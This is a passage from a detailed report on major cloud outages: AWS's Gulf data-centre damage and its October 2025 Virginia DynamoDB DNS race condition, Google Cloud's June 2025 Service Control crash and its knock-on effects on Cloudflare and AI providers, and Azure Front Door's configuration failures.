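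Banks also faced a legal obstacle, because Gulf states, including the UAE, normally restrict them from storing customers' data abroad. Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026), citing a report in The Banker, says the UAE's central bank gave banks short-term permission to move some data to foreign data centres. That report is dated 10 March, eight days after AWS began urging customers to switch to another region. Semafor found no similar relaxation elsewhere in the Gulf.

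Governments have reasons for such rules, including keeping citizens' records under the jurisdiction of their own courts, but the rules also keep every copy within range of the same attack. Governments can avoid this by agreeing on a foreign location in advance. RUSI gives the example of Estonia's "data embassy", which keeps copies of state data on servers abroad. It also cites Ukraine, which expanded its digital public services while under Russian attack. Emergency permission is a poor substitute because a bank can't test a move that the law forbids, and the original data may be unreadable by the time permission arrives.

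### Months of repair and permanent losses

On 1 March AWS expected to restore power within hours. On 2 March it expected recovery to take at least a day. According to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026), AWS still could not support customers' applications in either region on 30 April. It had suspended billing and expected recovery to take several more months. Pingoru marks the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, after 50 days, but AWS's later notices show this is wrong.

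On 15 September AWS said that some of the data could not be recovered. In the UAE this applied to data held only in mec1-az2, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), while AWS continued to work on the rest of the region. In Bahrain it applied to all data held only in that region. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports AWS's explanation that the Bahrain damage exceeded what its multi-zone services are designed to withstand. Customers there could therefore lose their data even if they had paid for copies in several zones, unless they had another copy outside the region.

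AWS says most customers in both regions had restarted elsewhere, but does not say in its notices how many lost data or how much. It also lists mec1-az1, the UAE zone that was working normally in early March, as affected, without explaining what happened to it. In November, Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* still showed major outages in both regions, and AWS had promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

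The damage lasted far longer than a typical software fault, but it stayed close to where the drones struck. Chan contrasts the limited disruption with earlier AWS software failures that people noticed around the world. The control plane in the UAE region was impaired, so customers couldn't start servers in a zone that still had power. But no bad setting or faulty update spread to other regions, and a customer in Frankfurt would probably have noticed nothing.

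A software fault usually leaves the machines intact, so engineers can often restore an earlier version and have most customers running again within hours. In the Gulf, AWS had to get permission from local authorities and replace equipment in places that could be struck again. On 2 April, the day of Pattanaik's report on Bahrain, the Microsoft 365 fault described earlier cut off users from London to Tokyo for a little over an hour.

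## AWS Northern Virginia, October 2025: a regional failure felt worldwide

In October 2025 a software fault disrupted AWS's busiest region, Northern Virginia, for more than 14 hours without damaging any machines. People in the United States, Britain and Australia noticed the disruption. The fault began on Sunday 19 October at 23:48 Pacific time, which AWS uses for its times. It was then 02:48 on Monday in Virginia and 07:48 in London.

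DynamoDB, a database service that many companies use to store user information and other important data, was the first to fail. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told PBS that it was "one of the record-keepers of the modern internet". Many of AWS's own services also keep their working records in DynamoDB, and this dependence was the main reason the outage lasted as long as it did.

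### How the address disappeared

To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the service's name in DNS and gets back the numerical addresses of some load balancers. The set of load balancers changes as demand shifts and hardware fails, so software has to keep the list current. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the two parts of that software. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the ones that should receive traffic and how much each should get. The Enactor copies the plan into AWS's DNS service. AWS runs three independent Enactors, each in a different zone, so that updates continue if a zone fails.

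The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when two programs happen to act in an unlucky order. It took four steps, shown here with invented plan numbers:

1. The first Enactor picked up plan 10, checked that it was newer than the plan already in use, and began applying it to one DynamoDB address after another. It ran unusually slowly and had to retry several of them.
2. Meanwhile the Planner kept producing plans. The second Enactor picked up plan 60 and quickly applied it to every address.
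3. The second Enactor then started its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and wrote plan 10 over plan 60. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and that check was now out of date.
4. The clean-up deleted plan 10 because it was so old. But plan 10 was now in use, so deleting it removed every numerical address from the record.

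DynamoDB's servers were still running, but clients could not open new connections to them. The loss of the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that blocked all later updates, so the Enactors could not repair the record and engineers had to correct it by hand.

Checking the plan's age again at the moment of writing would have prevented the overwrite, and a rule against deleting a plan in use would have prevented the empty record. AWS says it will fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans, but gives no details. Gergely points out in *What caused the large AWS outage?* that AWS has not explained why the first Enactor was slow, or said whether an Enactor had ever fallen so far behind before. If one had, AWS may have missed a warning of the October failure.

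The redundancy itself made this failure possible, because the damage came from a collision between two running Enactors. The beta-factor model does not cover such a case, because it represents only failures in which redundant copies stop working.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them, so other regions were probably running software with the same flaw. It did not cause the same failure there because the unlucky timing occurred in only one region and each region has its own address record for DynamoDB.

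### Why servers would not start

Engineers traced the problem to DynamoDB's DNS record at 00:38, 50 minutes after it began. By 01:15 they had a temporary fix for some internal services, and by 02:25 they had restored all the addresses. Customers could connect again by 02:40, as their machines discarded the stored copies of the empty record. The outage would have lasted less than three hours without the knock-on effects.

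EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, took much longer to recover. Its management system holds a lease on each physical machine, a temporary record that the machine is under its control. The system renews the lease by checking the machine every few minutes, and those checks depend on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases expired across the region. Virtual servers that were already running did not need a current lease, but EC2 could start new ones only on machines that had one. Customers who requested servers after 02:25 got an "insufficient capacity" error, even though the physical machines were working.

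The management system then tried to renew all the missing leases at once. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse, in which retries and queued work overload a system so much that it cannot recover even after the first fault is fixed.

A system can work at full speed and achieve nothing. Suppose 1,000 machines request a lease at once, and the manager handles the requests in order, taking one second each. A request expires after 60 seconds, and the machine then sends another. The first 60 machines get their leases. The other 940 requests expire but stay in the queue, so the manager wastes the next 940 seconds on them. By the time it reaches the second batch, those requests have expired too, and the same happens to every later batch. The fix is to empty the queue and admit only as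 many requests at a time as the manager can finish before they expire. If it admits 50 at a time, all 1,000 machines have leases in under 17 minutes.

AWS has not published the real numbers, but its engineers did much the same. They had no established procedure for this situation and tried several other measures first. At 04:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the management servers, which cleared the queues. By 05:28 every machine had a lease again, three hours after DynamoDB's address came back.

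DynamoDB had collapsed in a similar way in Virginia ten years earlier, in September 2015. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes how a brief network fault led many storage servers to request, all at once, their data assignments from a central directory. The responses had grown so long that they arrived too late, and the servers kept retrying. About 55% of customers' requests failed. Engineers could not add capacity to the directory until they paused the servers' requests, because the overload blocked their own commands. AWS had therefore long known how such a collapse works, but it had not prepared for one in the system that manages its physical machines.

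### A backlog, then false alarms

Once the leases were back, EC2 could start servers, but many of them could not communicate because their network settings had not arrived. A separate system sends those settings, and it had hours of delayed updates to send out. From 06:21 it fell further behind. Settings did not arrive at normal speed until 10:36, so AWS counts server launches as failing until then, although some had succeeded from 05:28.

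The late settings then disrupted the health checks on AWS's network load balancers, which test each machine and withdraw any that fail. New servers were going into service before their network settings had arrived, so some healthy machines failed a check and then passed a moment later. Machines repeatedly went in and out of service, which overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered an automatic failover that took capacity in whole zones out of use, leaving some customers with too few servers to carry their traffic.

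AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 06:52, but engineers did not turn off the automatic failover until 09:36. All the healthy machines then returned to service and the connection errors stopped. The health checks had wrongly reported these machines as failed, and the failover did damage by taking them out of service in response. The opposite error occurred in London a year later, when a controller registered a healthy power supply although the building had no power.

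Automatic server replacement also did harm. Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large datasets, replaces servers whose login credentials have expired. During the outage it could not renew credentials, so it began replacing servers, but EC2 could not supply new ones. The affected clusters, or groups of servers, could not answer queries while they waited for replacements. Lambda, which runs short programs on demand, lost some of its internal servers after failed health checks and could not replace them either. Its engineers held back background jobs to prioritise requests that someone was waiting on.

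AWS plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during such a failover, and to slow incoming work when queues grow long. It is also adding a test of how the lease system recovers at large scale. These repairs are sensible because most of the outage came from how systems recovered from the original error.

### Fourteen and a half hours

Based on AWS's times, the outage lasted 14 hours 32 minutes, from 23:48 on 19 October to 14:20 on 20 October. The address record was empty for 2 hours 37 minutes of that time, or 18%.

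| Service | Back to normal (Pacific time) | Time since 23:48 |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | 02:40 | 2 h 52 min |
| Amazon Connect, for call centres | 13:20 | 13 h 32 min |
| New virtual servers | 13:50 | 14 h 2 min |
| Lambda | 14:15 | 14 h 27 min |
| Services for running packaged applications | 14:20 | 14 h 32 min |
| Last Redshift clusters | 04:05 on 21 October | 28 h 17 min |

Uptime Institute's *AWS outage* (2025) puts the length of the outage at nearly 15 hours, while ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) puts it at more than 15, because it counts until AWS announced at 15:01 that all services were back to normal. Some Redshift customers waited another 13 hours after that announcement for normal service.

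ThousandEyes notes that customers still had to clear queues and re-establish connections in their own systems after AWS had recovered. Information Age reported that 395 companies were still having trouble hours after the outage was supposedly over.

### What crossed the region's border

A customer with everything in Frankfurt should not have noticed a fault in Virginia. AWS lists three exceptions.

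For about an hour and a half, some customers could not sign in to the web console for regions outside Virginia. The problem affected people using an account's master login and some companies whose staff sign in through the company's own login system.

Redshift queries failed for some users in every AWS region from 23:47 to 01:20. Before running these users' queries, Redshift looked up their groups through the login and permissions service in Virginia. When that service failed, the queries failed too, even if the data, the servers and the user were all in Frankfurt. AWS calls this dependency a defect. Users created inside Redshift itself were unaffected.

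The support centre also failed, even though it switched to another region as designed. It relied on a system that supplies information about customers' accounts, and AWS had arranged for the centre to bypass that system if it failed to respond. Instead, the system responded with invalid information, and the centre locked out legitimate users. Until 02:40, customers could not open a support case or read an existing one.

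Customers could hardly have found these dependencies in advance. A company can rehearse the loss of Virginia by shutting down its own servers there, but AWS's login service in Virginia keeps running, so Redshift in Frankfurt still works and the rehearsal doesn't reveal the dependency. Only AWS can cut its other regions off from Virginia to find out what fails.

In December 2021, congestion on an internal network in Virginia had already exposed a more serious dependency by disabling several control planes. AWS (2021) reported that customers could not change their DNS entries for seven hours, although existing entries kept working. Because the DNS control plane runs only in Virginia, this probably affected customers in every region. AWS did not report the same failure in its 2025 summary.

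Much of the separation between regions worked in 2025. Customers using DynamoDB's "global tables", which keep copies of a database in several regions, could still read and change the copies outside Virginia. Those copies fell behind on changes made in Virginia but had caught up by 02:32. Virtual servers already running in Virginia stayed healthy throughout, so customers who had enough of them to need no new ones, a design called static stability, avoided the long delay in starting servers. Some of these customers still had connection errors when their load balancers wrongly took healthy servers out of service.

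### Who was affected, and why so many

According to *Biggest outages of 2025* (Malinga, 2025), Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, received more than 17 million user reports about the outage. The next largest outage of the year, at Sony's PlayStation Network, drew 3.9 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gave an earlier count of 11 million reports about more than 2,500 companies. One person may have filed several reports, so these totals are not counts of people. ISPreview (2025) cites a more direct measure from the internet company Cloudflare, which saw traffic from the Virginia region's network fall by as much as 68% at 09:00 London time.

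The failures reached many parts of daily life:

- **Banking and payments:** Lloyds Bank went offline, according to Cath and Le (2025), in *Amazon Cloud Outage Reveals Democratic Deficit in Relying on Big Tech*. The payment app Venmo and the trading app Robinhood failed or slowed badly.
- **Government:** British taxpayers could not reach the tax authority's online portal.
- **Communication:** Signal stopped working, and Slack and Zoom had problems.
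- **Transport and telecoms:** Users reported trouble with United Airlines, Lyft, T-Mobile and Verizon, according to Database Trends and Applications' *Massive AWS Outage Felt Across the Internet, Renews Calls for Decentralization*.
- **Home and leisure:** Gergely mentions an interrupted Premier League football match and internet-connected mattresses that became effectively useless.

The evidence is weakest for the airline and the phone companies, because customers whose apps stop working may blame the phone network. Even careful writers made mistakes that day, including Cath and Le, who first listed Wikipedia as relying on AWS and later corrected this.

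Gergely notes that companies using Statuspage, a service from the software company Atlassian for announcing outages, also could not update their pages to tell customers what was wrong.

The disruption probably spread worldwide mainly because companies with users all over the world had put essential systems in Virginia. Europeans could lose a service even while AWS's European regions kept working. Snapchat, for example, drew about 990,000 reports in Europe, slightly more than the 945,000 in the United States and Canada, no doubt partly because the outage began when Europeans were getting up and most Americans were asleep. A few AWS functions also failed outside Virginia, but those failures were narrow and lasted less than three hours, so they can't explain most of the disruption.

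Virginia is AWS's oldest and most-used region and usually its cheapest, according to Uptime Institute. Doug Madory of the network-monitoring company Kentik told Fortune (2025) that it handles "orders of magnitude" more data than AWS's nearest region, in Ohio, and that many customers use it regardless of where they are in the world.

Uptime Institute (2025) suggests that the affected customers had probably decided that running in several regions was not worth the cost and complexity. Their decision may have been reasonable. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes a consultant, Roman Siewko, who put availability at 99.84% over the previous year and 99.95% over five years. That is about 14 hours of downtime in one year and 22 hours in five, so this outage accounted for roughly two-thirds of the five-year total. A small business might accept 22 hours of downtime in five years rather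 than pay for a second region. But when thousands of businesses make the same choice about the same region, their outages happen at the same time, as they did for the 100 firms on one system.

### Earlier failures in the same region

AWS's Northern Virginia region had failed several times before, and AWS had promised repairs each time. The comparison below uses AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) and *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020), the 2021 account already mentioned, and AWS (2023). Each duration ends when the service that failed first had recovered, except the 2025 figure, which covers the whole outage.

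| Outage | What set it off | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | A mistyped command removed too many servers from S3 | 4 h 17 min |
| November 2020 | Added servers pushed Kinesis, which handles streams of data, over an operating-system limit | 17 h 8 min |
| December 2021 | An automatic expansion flooded an internal network with connection attempts | 6 h 52 min |
| June 2023 | Part of Lambda grew past a size it had never reached before | 3 h 48 min |
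| October 2025 | Two Enactors collided and emptied DynamoDB's address record | 14 h 32 min |

AWS fixed the specific fault each time, and none of the later outages repeated an earlier trigger. After the 2017 outage, it changed the tool so that one command could no longer take a system below its minimum capacity. After the 2020 outage, it moved Kinesis to fewer, larger servers to stay under the limit.

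Slow recovery was a more persistent problem. In 2017 AWS had to restart parts of S3 that it had not fully restarted in its larger regions for many years, and this took longer than it expected. In 2020 engineers could bring back only a few hundred of Kinesis's many thousands of servers per hour, because a faster restart would have overloaded them. In 2021 a flaw in AWS's software stopped programs from waiting long enough between retries, which kept the network congested. When the lease system collapsed in 2025, AWS had again not tested recovery at the scale it needed.

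AWS also repeatedly lost the tools it uses to inform and help customers, as each repair removed one dependency and the next outage exposed another. In 2017 staff could not update individual services on the public status page for two hours, because the update tool depended on S3. AWS changed the tool to run across several regions. In 2020 the tool depended on a login service that had failed along with Kinesis, so staff had to use an unfamiliar backup. In 2021 customers could not open support cases for nearly seven hours, and AWS promised a support system that would run in several regions simultaneously. By 2025 the support centre could switch to another region, but after it did, bad account information locked customers out.

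AWS had more success dividing services into "cells", separate copies that each handle part of the work, so that a fault in one leaves the others running. The 2023 failure stayed within a single Lambda cell. So did a Kinesis failure in July 2024, in which a management system wrongly marked healthy servers as unhealthy and moved work away from them, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* (2024). But AWS's own services used that cell, so the failure still disrupted several of them for nearly seven hours.

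Cells help only if the systems in front of them are divided too. In 2025, customers using DynamoDB's public address in Virginia all depended on the same DNS record. AWS makes a single DNS plan for the whole region because this makes shared capacity much easier to manage. Separate plans for different groups of customers would be harder to run, but an error in one might have cut off only part of the region.

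## Google Cloud, June 2025: one policy entry stops every region

At about 10:45 Pacific time on Thursday 12 June 2025, early evening in London, Google Cloud began refusing customers' requests in all its regions. One database entry exposed a flaw everywhere because Google copied the entry around the world within seconds, whereas the software fault at AWS four months later struck only one region. The main disruption at Google lasted three hours.

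Before a Google service acts on a request, the program that failed, Service Control, checks whether the sender has permission and is within quota, the limit on how much of a service a customer may use. Customers' software sends these requests through an application programming interface (API) to read a stored file, start a server or query an AI model. Google runs Service Control separately in each region, where it reads policies from that region's own database.

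### Staged code, instant data

Google published its full incident report the next day. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from the ticketing company Ventrata, reproduces it. Two changes, made two weeks apart, combined to cause the failure.

On 29 May Google began releasing code that added more quota checks to Service Control. It rolled the code out region by region so that a fault would show up in one place before it reached the rest. No fault showed up, because the faulty lines would run only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, compares such code to a land mine that nobody steps on while it is being laid.

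A new policy entry added on 12 June had some fields unintentionally left blank. Google manages quotas globally, so its database system copied the entry to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed in each region. It then restarted, read the same entry and crashed again.

Google had therefore rolled out the code in stages, but not the data that triggered its flaw. A staged rollout tests new code only against the data it processes during the rollout. By 12 June the flawed code was in every region, and the triggering data reached them all within seconds. A customer with servers in five regions relied on five separate installations of Service Control, but for this fault β, the shared fraction of failures, was 1.

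Releasing the data to one region at a time would probably have confined the failure to the first region. Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten, so a 15-minute pause after the first region might have been enough. They might have reacted more slowly to trouble in a single region, because Congdon (2025) thinks the worldwide scale helped get their attention (*When Red Buttons Arent Enough*). Even so, an hour's pause would be a minor inconvenience for most quota changes.

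It is unclear how the blank fields got into the entry. In its first short account, Google (2025) blamed an "invalid automated quota update", but the full report does not call the change automated and says Google afterwards froze "manual policy pushes". Hochstein also asks whether this was the first policy change since Google released the code. If it was the first to use the new checks, Google first tested them in production in all its regions at once.

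### The missing flag and the red button

In its report, Google blames the lack of a feature flag, a setting that keeps new code switched off after installation. Engineers can then switch the code on for a few projects or regions at a time, normally starting with Google's own internal projects. Google says a flag would have let it catch the fault in staging, before the fault reached customers.

Hochstein reasonably asks how Google can know this, given that the fault stayed hidden in live use for two weeks. If Google had switched on the flag in one region on 29 May and in all the others by 8 June, every region would still have been running the new code when the blank fields arrived on 12 June. A flag would have helped only if Google had still been switching it on by then, or if someone had first tested the code with a similar policy. Google may have meant that its normal tests would have included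 such a policy, but Google doesn't explain this in its report.

The code did have a "red button", Google's term for an emergency switch that turns off the faulty path. Engineers had it ready about 25 minutes after the crashes began and had applied it everywhere within 40 minutes. They chose it so quickly that Congdon suspects it was the original safety plan for the new code. Writing and releasing corrected code would probably have taken longer, but an emergency switch can only shorten a failure that has already spread. Congdon concludes that such switches are necessary but no substitute for trying out new code gradually.

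### Why Iowa recovered last

Once the faulty path was off, Service Control could restart normally, and the smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of Google's larger regions, in Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the policy database they all had to read. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours 40 minutes.

The usual protection is randomised exponential backoff, in which a program that gets no answer waits before asking again, and waits longer after each failure. Suppose 10,000 copies restart together and the database can answer 100 requests a second. If every copy asks again each second, the database receives nearly 100 times what it can handle. With backoff, each copy waits a random time of up to one second after its first failure, and the limit doubles after each further failure. Once the limit reaches 128 seconds, the 10,000 copies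 would send only about 78 requests a second, which the database could handle. The waits must be random, because copies that all waited exactly 128 seconds would return together.

Service Control lacked this protection. Engineers had to hold back the restarts by hand and send some traffic to other databases, much as AWS's engineers later limited incoming work to end the congestive collapse of their lease system. Hochstein points out that a system behaves differently during recovery than in normal use, which makes this kind of flaw hard to find by testing. Before this outage, thousands of copies of Service Control would rarely have had reason to restart at once.

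### Refused requests and running servers

Google says the outage did not affect existing streaming or infrastructure resources, so servers that were already on kept running. Converlens (2025), a software company that uses Google Cloud, confirmed that its servers and databases stayed up. However, many new requests to Google's services failed with a "service unavailable" error.

This protected customers less than it might seem to, because a running web server often has to fetch a picture or a document from Google's storage service, and each fetch is a new request. Static stability would not have been enough, since some everyday work also had to pass through the failed checks. Google's list of affected products has 75 entries for its cloud, including storage, databases, DNS and the login and permissions service, and ten for its office software, including Gmail and Google Meet.

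The symptoms varied. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) reports that identical requests to the fitness service Fitbit failed from some parts of the world and succeeded from others. Spotify mostly returned an error meaning that the user lacked permission, although nobody had to log in again. ThousandEyes attributes the variation partly to bad data reaching regions at different times, which is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that the data was copied within seconds. Its other explanation, that services check permissions at different times and respond differently to a failed check, is more convincing.

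Ventrata's customers had trouble with online orders and payments. Persona's *Widespread platform outage due to Google Cloud issues* (2025) records an outage across its platform, which companies use to verify people's identities.

### The outage as GitLab saw it

GitLab stores software code for other companies and runs their automated tests. According to its own account in *Incident Review* (Kyrala, 2025), the disruption lasted 2 hours 56 minutes, from 10:50 to 13:46 Pacific time. GitLab Pages, which publishes customers' websites, failed completely because it keeps its files in Google's storage service. Tests ran late, and uploads of their results failed.

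GitLab runs in three zones and can normally move traffic away from one that fails. This time all three were equally affected, so its engineers could do little except wait for Google.

GitLab's staff also lost many of the tools they would have used to understand the problem. GitLab stored its performance measurements with Google, so its charts had gaps. Google's console would not load, so staff could not open a support case and had to reach Google through email and a shared Slack channel. The staff handbook was down too, and people struggled to remember the escalation procedure and the customer number that Google would ask for. incident.io, the service GitLab used to coordinate its response, had also lost alerts to on-call engineers' Android phones, according to IsDown's *Outage in incident.io* (2025).

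Google's public status page might have saved them some of this work, but it stayed green because the system behind it had failed in the same outage. Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began. By then it had known the cause for about 50 minutes and had already applied the red button. Congdon suspects that caution may have added to the delay, because someone has to authorise a message saying that everything is down. The first notice, copied in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), gave no cause or workaround.

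### From Google to Cloudflare's customers

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, runs much of its own network but still had a serious outage that day, lasting 2 hours 28 minutes. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, trace it to Workers KV, a storage service that Cloudflare's other products use to look up settings and users' identities. Workers KV runs independently in each Cloudflare location and keeps copies of recently used data there, but the authoritative copy of all its data is in a central store. An outside cloud provider hosted part of that store. Hartman and Desai don't name the provider, but the timing leaves little doubt that it was Google, and ThousandEyes also links Cloudflare's trouble to failed permission checks at Google.

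About 90% of requests to Workers KV failed, because they needed data that was not in a local copy. Products that depended on it then failed in turn:

- **Access**, which controls employees' logins to their companies' applications, rejected every login that required checking a person's identity.
- **Workers AI**, which runs AI models for customers, failed on every request, because it gets its routing information from Workers KV.
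- **AutoRAG**, which uses AI models to search a customer's documents, went down because it depends on Workers AI. It was three steps away from Google.
- **WARP**, which connects employees' devices securely, lost its emergency disconnect override, because the override also needed Workers KV.

The outage did not directly affect Cloudflare's DNS, firewall or delivery of stored web pages, so most websites behind Cloudflare probably stayed up.

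The outage came while Cloudflare was moving Workers KV to sturdier storage. It had removed one storage provider as part of that work, which left a gap in its redundancy. During the outage, its engineers started moving the most important data to Cloudflare's own machines, but Google's service came back before they could finish. During recovery, Cloudflare had a smaller problem similar to the one in Iowa, as its products all tried to refill their local copies at once and hit limits on how fast they could read.

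The outage then spread to Cloudflare's customers. Craft CMS's *Craft Cloud is experiencing issues* (2025) reports that websites on its hosting service went down and recovered with Cloudflare. Optimizely's *Third Party vendor outage affecting DXP and Graph services* (2025) reports errors for some users of its tools for running websites, and repeats Cloudflare's explanation that an unnamed supplier had failed. A shop whose website ran on either service could have lost sales because of a blank field in Google's database, even if it bought nothing from Google and did not know that Cloudflare was a Google customer.

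Cloudflare accepted responsibility for choosing the dependency and fixed it quickly. *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025), published on 8 August, says the company had rebuilt the storage behind Workers KV to remove single points of failure.

### AI services

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported errors on its API, developer console and Claude.ai website, and named Google Cloud as the cause. According to its notices, copied in IsDown's *Elevated errors on the API, Console and Claude.ai* (2025), people could not upload images or files, but text-only requests would probably work. This suggests that the models were mostly still running and that the storage around them had failed. Half an hour later, however, Anthropic reported more errors on requests to all its models.

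The outage also disrupted companies that build on Claude. *Previous incidents* (2025), the status page of the AI app-building service Softgen, traces Softgen's disruption through Anthropic and other AI suppliers back to Google. A second AI supplier kept as a backup might well have failed at the same time.

The link between Google and OpenAI's login problems that day is less certain. OpenAI confirmed problems with single sign-on and other login methods, but IsDown's *Log in issues* (2025) shows that OpenAI blamed "multiple external internet providers" without naming any. The timing fits an outage at Google, Cloudflare or both.

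The outage also affected Google's own AI products, including the API for its Gemini models. Vertex AI Online Prediction, which runs AI models for Google's customers, was the last product to recover.

| Service | Back to normal (Pacific time) | Time since 10:45 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's regions except us-central1 | 12:48 | 2 h 3 min |
| Cloudflare | 13:28 | 2 h 43 min |
| GitLab | 13:46 | 3 h 1 min |
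| Google's main incident | 13:49 | 3 h 4 min |
| Anthropic | 13:55 | 3 h 10 min |
| Dataflow, for bulk data processing | 17:10 | 6 h 25 min |
| Vertex AI Online Prediction | 18:18 | 7 h 33 min |

The late recoveries explain why published durations differ so much. Google gives three hours for the main incident, while Pingoru counts 7 hours 27 minutes until the last product was working. Google did not explain why Vertex AI took so long. Its notices mention restoring normal capacity in the Belgium and Singapore regions long after Service Control had recovered there.

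### What Google promised to repair

Google promised to put every change to critical programs behind a feature flag that is off by default, and to check that its systems use randomised backoff. It also promised to release globally copied data gradually, with enough time to notice problems, even where the business wants changes to take effect everywhere at once. Congdon considers gradual release the most important repair. The sequence of events supports that view, because only this repair would have kept the bad entry out of most regions whatever the state of the code.

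With slower copying, regions will apply different limits to the same customer while a new quota spreads, and Hochstein wonders whether such inconsistencies will cause an outage in a few years. Slower copying would also delay a lower limit meant to stop a runaway program from spending money, which a customer would want applied everywhere immediately. Google could perhaps keep a fast route for emergencies, but a mistake sent by that route would again reach every region.

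Google also said that Service Control would "fail open", meaning that it would let requests through if one of its checks stopped working. This is sensible for quotas, because the worst result is usually that some customers briefly use more than their share. It would be dangerous for permissions, because strangers could read private data. Google has not said which checks will fail open. Cloudflare's Access is designed to reject logins that it can't check. During the outage, Cloudflare relaxed one safeguard by switching off some of the calls behind Turnstile, its test for telling people from bots. This let visitors reach websites again, but for a while an attacker might have been able to reuse a proof of passing the test.

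There is little public evidence about whether Google made these repairs, except for its promise to inform customers sooner. It does not appear to have published a follow-up like Cloudflare's, and outsiders can't inspect how it copies its policies. In the London power failure 16 months later, Google took even longer to post its first public notice than it had in June 2025.

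## Azure's network failures, October 2025 to September 2026

On 29 October 2025, one faulty batch of settings caused a worldwide outage of Azure Front Door, the service through which many websites receive their visitors. Microsoft was already copying new settings to the service gradually, a precaution Google had promised to adopt after its own outage in June 2025. On 23 July 2026, a repair error cut off Azure's West US region, in California, from the outside for nearly five hours. On 30 September 2026, an overload disrupted Azure network gateways in 33 regions, although the gateways that lost their connections regained them without help from engineers.

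### What Azure Front Door does

When someone opens a website that uses Front Door, they first connect to a nearby edge site, one of more than 210 where Microsoft keeps servers around the world. A server there filters out attacks and answers from a stored copy of the page if it can. Otherwise, it passes the request to the website's own servers. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), who help run the service at Microsoft, describe it in *Azure Front Door* as the central entry point from the internet to customers' applications. Many of Microsoft's own services also rely on it.

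Front Door withstands equipment failures well because other sites take over the visitors if a server, a site or even a whole region fails. But visitors to any customer's website may arrive at any Front Door site, so every site needs the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers, and a harmful setting from one customer can reach every site.

The control plane translates each customer's settings into a form the edge servers can read. Microsoft takes two to three weeks to roll out new code for Front Door, but customers expect a new routing or security rule to work everywhere within five to ten minutes. A system called ConfigShield therefore sends new settings to a test stage and then to larger and larger groups of sites. It used to wait about a minute at each stage and continued only if errors and delays stayed within strict limits. After a complete rollout, it saved the settings as the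 "last known good" configuration, a stored version the system could return to later.

### A crash that came five minutes late

Boltrics' *Microsoft Root Cause Analysis* (2025), a Microsoft customer's reproduction of Microsoft's final review, traces the failure to a sequence of valid changes to customers' settings. Two different versions of the control plane's software handled the changes and produced a result that was incompatible with the edge servers. Microsoft's tests had not covered every feature across different versions.

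The edge servers loaded the new settings and kept serving visitors, but crashed later while clearing old settings from memory. To clear data safely, a server has to count how many of its processes still use it, and the counting code had a bug.

| Time (UTC) | 29 October 2025 |
|---|---|
| 15:35 | The control plane produces the faulty settings |
| 15:36 | Test servers load them, and the checks pass |
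| 15:39 | Most edge sites have them |
| 15:41 | The first servers crash, in the test stage |
| 15:43 | ConfigShield blocks all further changes |
| 15:45 | Servers are crashing at edge sites worldwide |

A staged rollout can stop a fault at one stage only if it waits there longer than the fault takes to appear. With waits of one minute and a fault that takes five, new settings can pass through about five stages before anything goes wrong. Waiting six minutes after the test stage would probably have kept this fault away from the public, but would also have used up most of the time in which customers expected their changes to take effect.

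ConfigShield had stopped a similar fault earlier that month. Settings created on 7 October crashed servers while they were loading, so the checks failed and the rollout halted. Two days later, engineers cleaning up the stuck settings by hand bypassed ConfigShield and let them through. According to Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, this reduced availability by about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa.

Microsoft at first gave a similar explanation for the larger outage. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* (2025) reports Microsoft's preliminary finding that a software defect had let the faulty settings bypass the checks. According to the final review, the settings went through the checks and passed. Preventing a bypass, which Microsoft had promised after 9 October, would therefore have made no difference on 29 October.

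### When the last known good copy is bad

ConfigShield had saved the faulty settings as the last known good configuration because the rollout had reached most sites before any server crashed. Restoring that copy would have reinstalled the fault. Microsoft also decided against restoring an older copy, citing "system stability". It does not elaborate, but an older copy would presumably have undone valid changes that customers had made since.

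Engineers instead started removing the faulty entries from the latest copy by hand at 17:10. At 17:26 they moved the Azure portal, the website where customers manage their services, off Front Door. They then blocked all customer changes so that nobody could reintroduce the fault, and at 17:40 began sending out the corrected copy. Every edge site could get it within ten minutes, but the outage lasted until 00:05, so more than three-quarters of its 8 hours 24 minutes came after Microsoft began sending out the fix.

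*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) attributes the delay partly to a defect in the recovery process. Each edge server keeps translated settings on its own disk and can restart from them in about an hour. The defect discarded all of these settings, although the vast majority were still valid, so the servers had to fetch and translate the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers again. This took about four and a half hours. Engineers also sent visitors back slowly, at first by hand and to only a few healthy sites, because the first sites to recover could not have handled all the visitors.

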